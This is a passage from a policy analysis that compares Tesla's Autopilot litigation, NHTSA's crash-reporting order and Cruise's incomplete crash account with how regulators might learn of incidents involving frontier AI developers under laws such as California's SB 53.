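The jurors also heard about other Autopilot crashes and Elon Musk's claims for the technology, and Tesla also blames that evidence for the verdict. Comparing this case with the two earlier trials that Tesla won over alleged design flaws does not isolate the effect of the data either. Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* points out that this was the first such trial in which the victim was a third party. A jury may sympathise more with a bystander than with a driver who ignored the warnings. The data probably made the verdict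 more likely and the punishment larger, but nobody can say by how much.

### The appeal

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the trial evidence "more than supported" it. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the region's federal appeals court. The case was still pending in August, according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026).

Florida's attorney general, joined by those of Alabama and Georgia, filed a brief supporting Tesla on 9 July. They argue that excessive punitive damages deter useful innovation. If the court upholds Tesla's liability, they want it to remove the punitive damages or limit them to three times the compensation Tesla owes, in line with a cap in Florida law. By the figures above, the cap would reduce the total to about $170 million. Tesla argues that the US Constitution limits punitive damages to the amount of the compensation,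 which would reduce the total to about $85 million.

Alabama supported Tesla six weeks before it served its subpoena on OpenAI. A state can want to see a company's records and also think a jury's punishment was too large, without contradicting itself. But a plaintiff who spends years recovering a record needs a large enough award to justify the cost.

### The order to report crashes

Lawsuits usually examine one crash at a time, while the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety agency, tries to monitor them all. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires carmakers to report certain crashes if an automated driving system or a driver-assistance system such as Autopilot was in use within 30 seconds of the impact. The deadline for reporting serious crashes is short and starts when the company learns of the crash. The agency revised the requirements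 in April 2025 (Carrier Management, 2025).

A serious car crash leaves evidence that the carmaker does not control, such as deaths, deployed airbags and ambulance calls. California's SB 53, by contrast, lets an AI developer make the first judgment about whether a model's conduct was dangerous enough to report. Even after a Tesla crash, though, outsiders often cannot tell from the wreck whether Autopilot was on, and Tesla holds the data that would show it.

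On 19 August 2025, less than three weeks after the verdict, NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's compliance with its crash-reporting order. NHTSA's *Compliance with Standing General Order 2021-01 Reporting Requirements* (2025) lists 123 reports, many submitted several months or more after the crash. The order required most of these reports within one or five days of Tesla learning of the crash. Tesla attributed the delays to a problem with its data collection, which it said it had fixed.

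In its *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), dated 25 September, NHTSA told Tesla to list every reportable crash that it knew about from consumer claims but had not reported. On 10 October, NHTSA sent a new version without this request. It instead asked how Tesla handles complaints and lawsuits that Tesla's own data does not support, and why Tesla had not reported one particular crash, which killed four people and which NHTSA cites from a newspaper article. Tesla may have had a good reason not to report this crash, for example if its data showed that the system was off. The new questions are easier to answer but less likely to reveal crashes that the press has missed.

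Tesla had until 21 November 2025 to reply. Failing to answer fully can cost up to $27,874 a day for each violation, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. The maximum for a violation of SB 53 is $1 million. NHTSA is not publicly known to have fined Tesla over the late reports.

Tesla may have under-reported crashes as well as reporting them late. In March 2026, in a separate investigation of how Tesla's system performs with poor camera visibility, NHTSA (2026) wrote that limits in the company's internal data and labelling could have led to under-reporting. Tesla reported one fatal crash from November 2023 in late June 2024, seven months later. The next day, according to NHTSA, it began developing an update to the software that detects poor visibility. Tesla's analysis suggested that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes the agency had identified.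 The timing shows why a regulator would want such reports within days, although it does not prove that preparing the report prompted the update.

The public sees much less than the agency. NHTSA publishes the reports in a data file with basic facts such as the month, the place, the model and the worst injury, but a company can claim that other entries are confidential business information. In 2025 Tesla did this to withhold the written account of each crash, the software version, and whether the car was on the kind of road the system was designed for. Readers of the public file could count Tesla's crashes but could seldom learn how one had happened. In NHTSA's inquiry, Tesla likewise has to give the agency a complete version of any file it considers confidential, along with a version for the public that Tesla has redacted.

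### Cruise's incomplete account

Cruise, a driverless taxi company owned by General Motors (GM), reported a crash on time but left out that its car had dragged a pedestrian. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco struck the pedestrian and threw her into the path of the Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over to the side of the road, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

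Cruise staff met officials from several agencies the next day and played a video of the crash. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. The DMV learned of the dragging from another government agency and then asked for the full footage, which it received on 13 October. Cruise insisted that it had shown the whole video at the meeting.

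The law firm Quinn Emanuel, which Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that a poor internet connection had probably kept officials from seeing the full video clearly. Cruise's staff had relied on the video to show the dragging and did not mention it aloud. More than 100 employees already knew about it. The lawyers blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude toward regulators, but did not find that Cruise had set out to deceive them.

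The Standing General Order required Cruise to describe the crash to NHTSA, and its early written reports left out the dragging, which a bad connection could not explain. NHTSA imposed a $1.5 million penalty in September 2024. Two months later Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report to influence an investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine. The California Public Utilities Commission, which regulates driverless passenger services in the state, had already imposed a $112,500 penalty.

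Together these penalties come to about $2.1 million, which is small compared with the more than $10 billion GM spent on Cruise. The DMV did far more damage on 24 October 2023, 22 days after the crash, when it suspended Cruise's permits to run cars without a driver. Its main grounds were that the cars were not safe enough for public roads and that Cruise had misrepresented information about their safety. Within days Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country, and its chief executive resigned in November. Cruise never recovered, and GM stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. The suspension was not the only cause, since GM cited the cost of expanding the service and growing competition.

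### Why outsiders could act

The plaintiffs in Florida could recover the snapshot because a physical copy existed outside Tesla's control. The police had seized the computer as evidence and kept it for five years, which the law let them do without Tesla's permission. Families who find ChatGPT conversations on a relative's phone have a similar advantage. But the transcripts of agents working inside an AI company normally exist only on its own servers or those of its suppliers. Plaintiffs in car crash cases may be losing the advantage too. The hacker told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has tightened access to crash data, and that he could not extract it from a car that crashed today.

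Cruise got into trouble with NHTSA because the agency's order already required it to report the crash. NHTSA only had to compare the report with what had happened. It did not have to prove that the car was defective or that Cruise had caused the pedestrian's injuries. Without the order, an incomplete account might have been only bad public relations. A reporting duty works this way only if somebody can obtain a second account of the same event. That was possible in Cruise's case because the crash happened on a city street, with an injured victim and emergency crews, and several agencies were asking questions and talking to each other.

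The DMV could act quickly, without suing or calculating damages, because Cruise needed its permission to operate. Every day without a permit cost Cruise money. But suspension is a blunt sanction because it stops the whole service, including cars that may be safer than human drivers, before a court has heard the company's side.

Even the threat of a suspension can change a company's behaviour. California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) threatened to suspend Tesla's licence to sell cars over its marketing of Autopilot, and Tesla avoided the suspension in February 2026 by changing that marketing. However, the DMV could not have withdrawn a driverless permit for Autopilot, because the system does not need one. The law treats the person at the wheel as the driver.

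Frontier developers are in much the same position as Tesla, since neither SB 53 nor Illinois's SB 315 requires a licence to train, test or release a model. The attorneys general had no permit to suspend when they asked OpenAI to stop its riskiest tests after the attack on Hugging Face. The emergency orders in Bauer-Kahan's bill would give California a power closer to the DMV's, but the state would still have to learn about an incident in time to use it.
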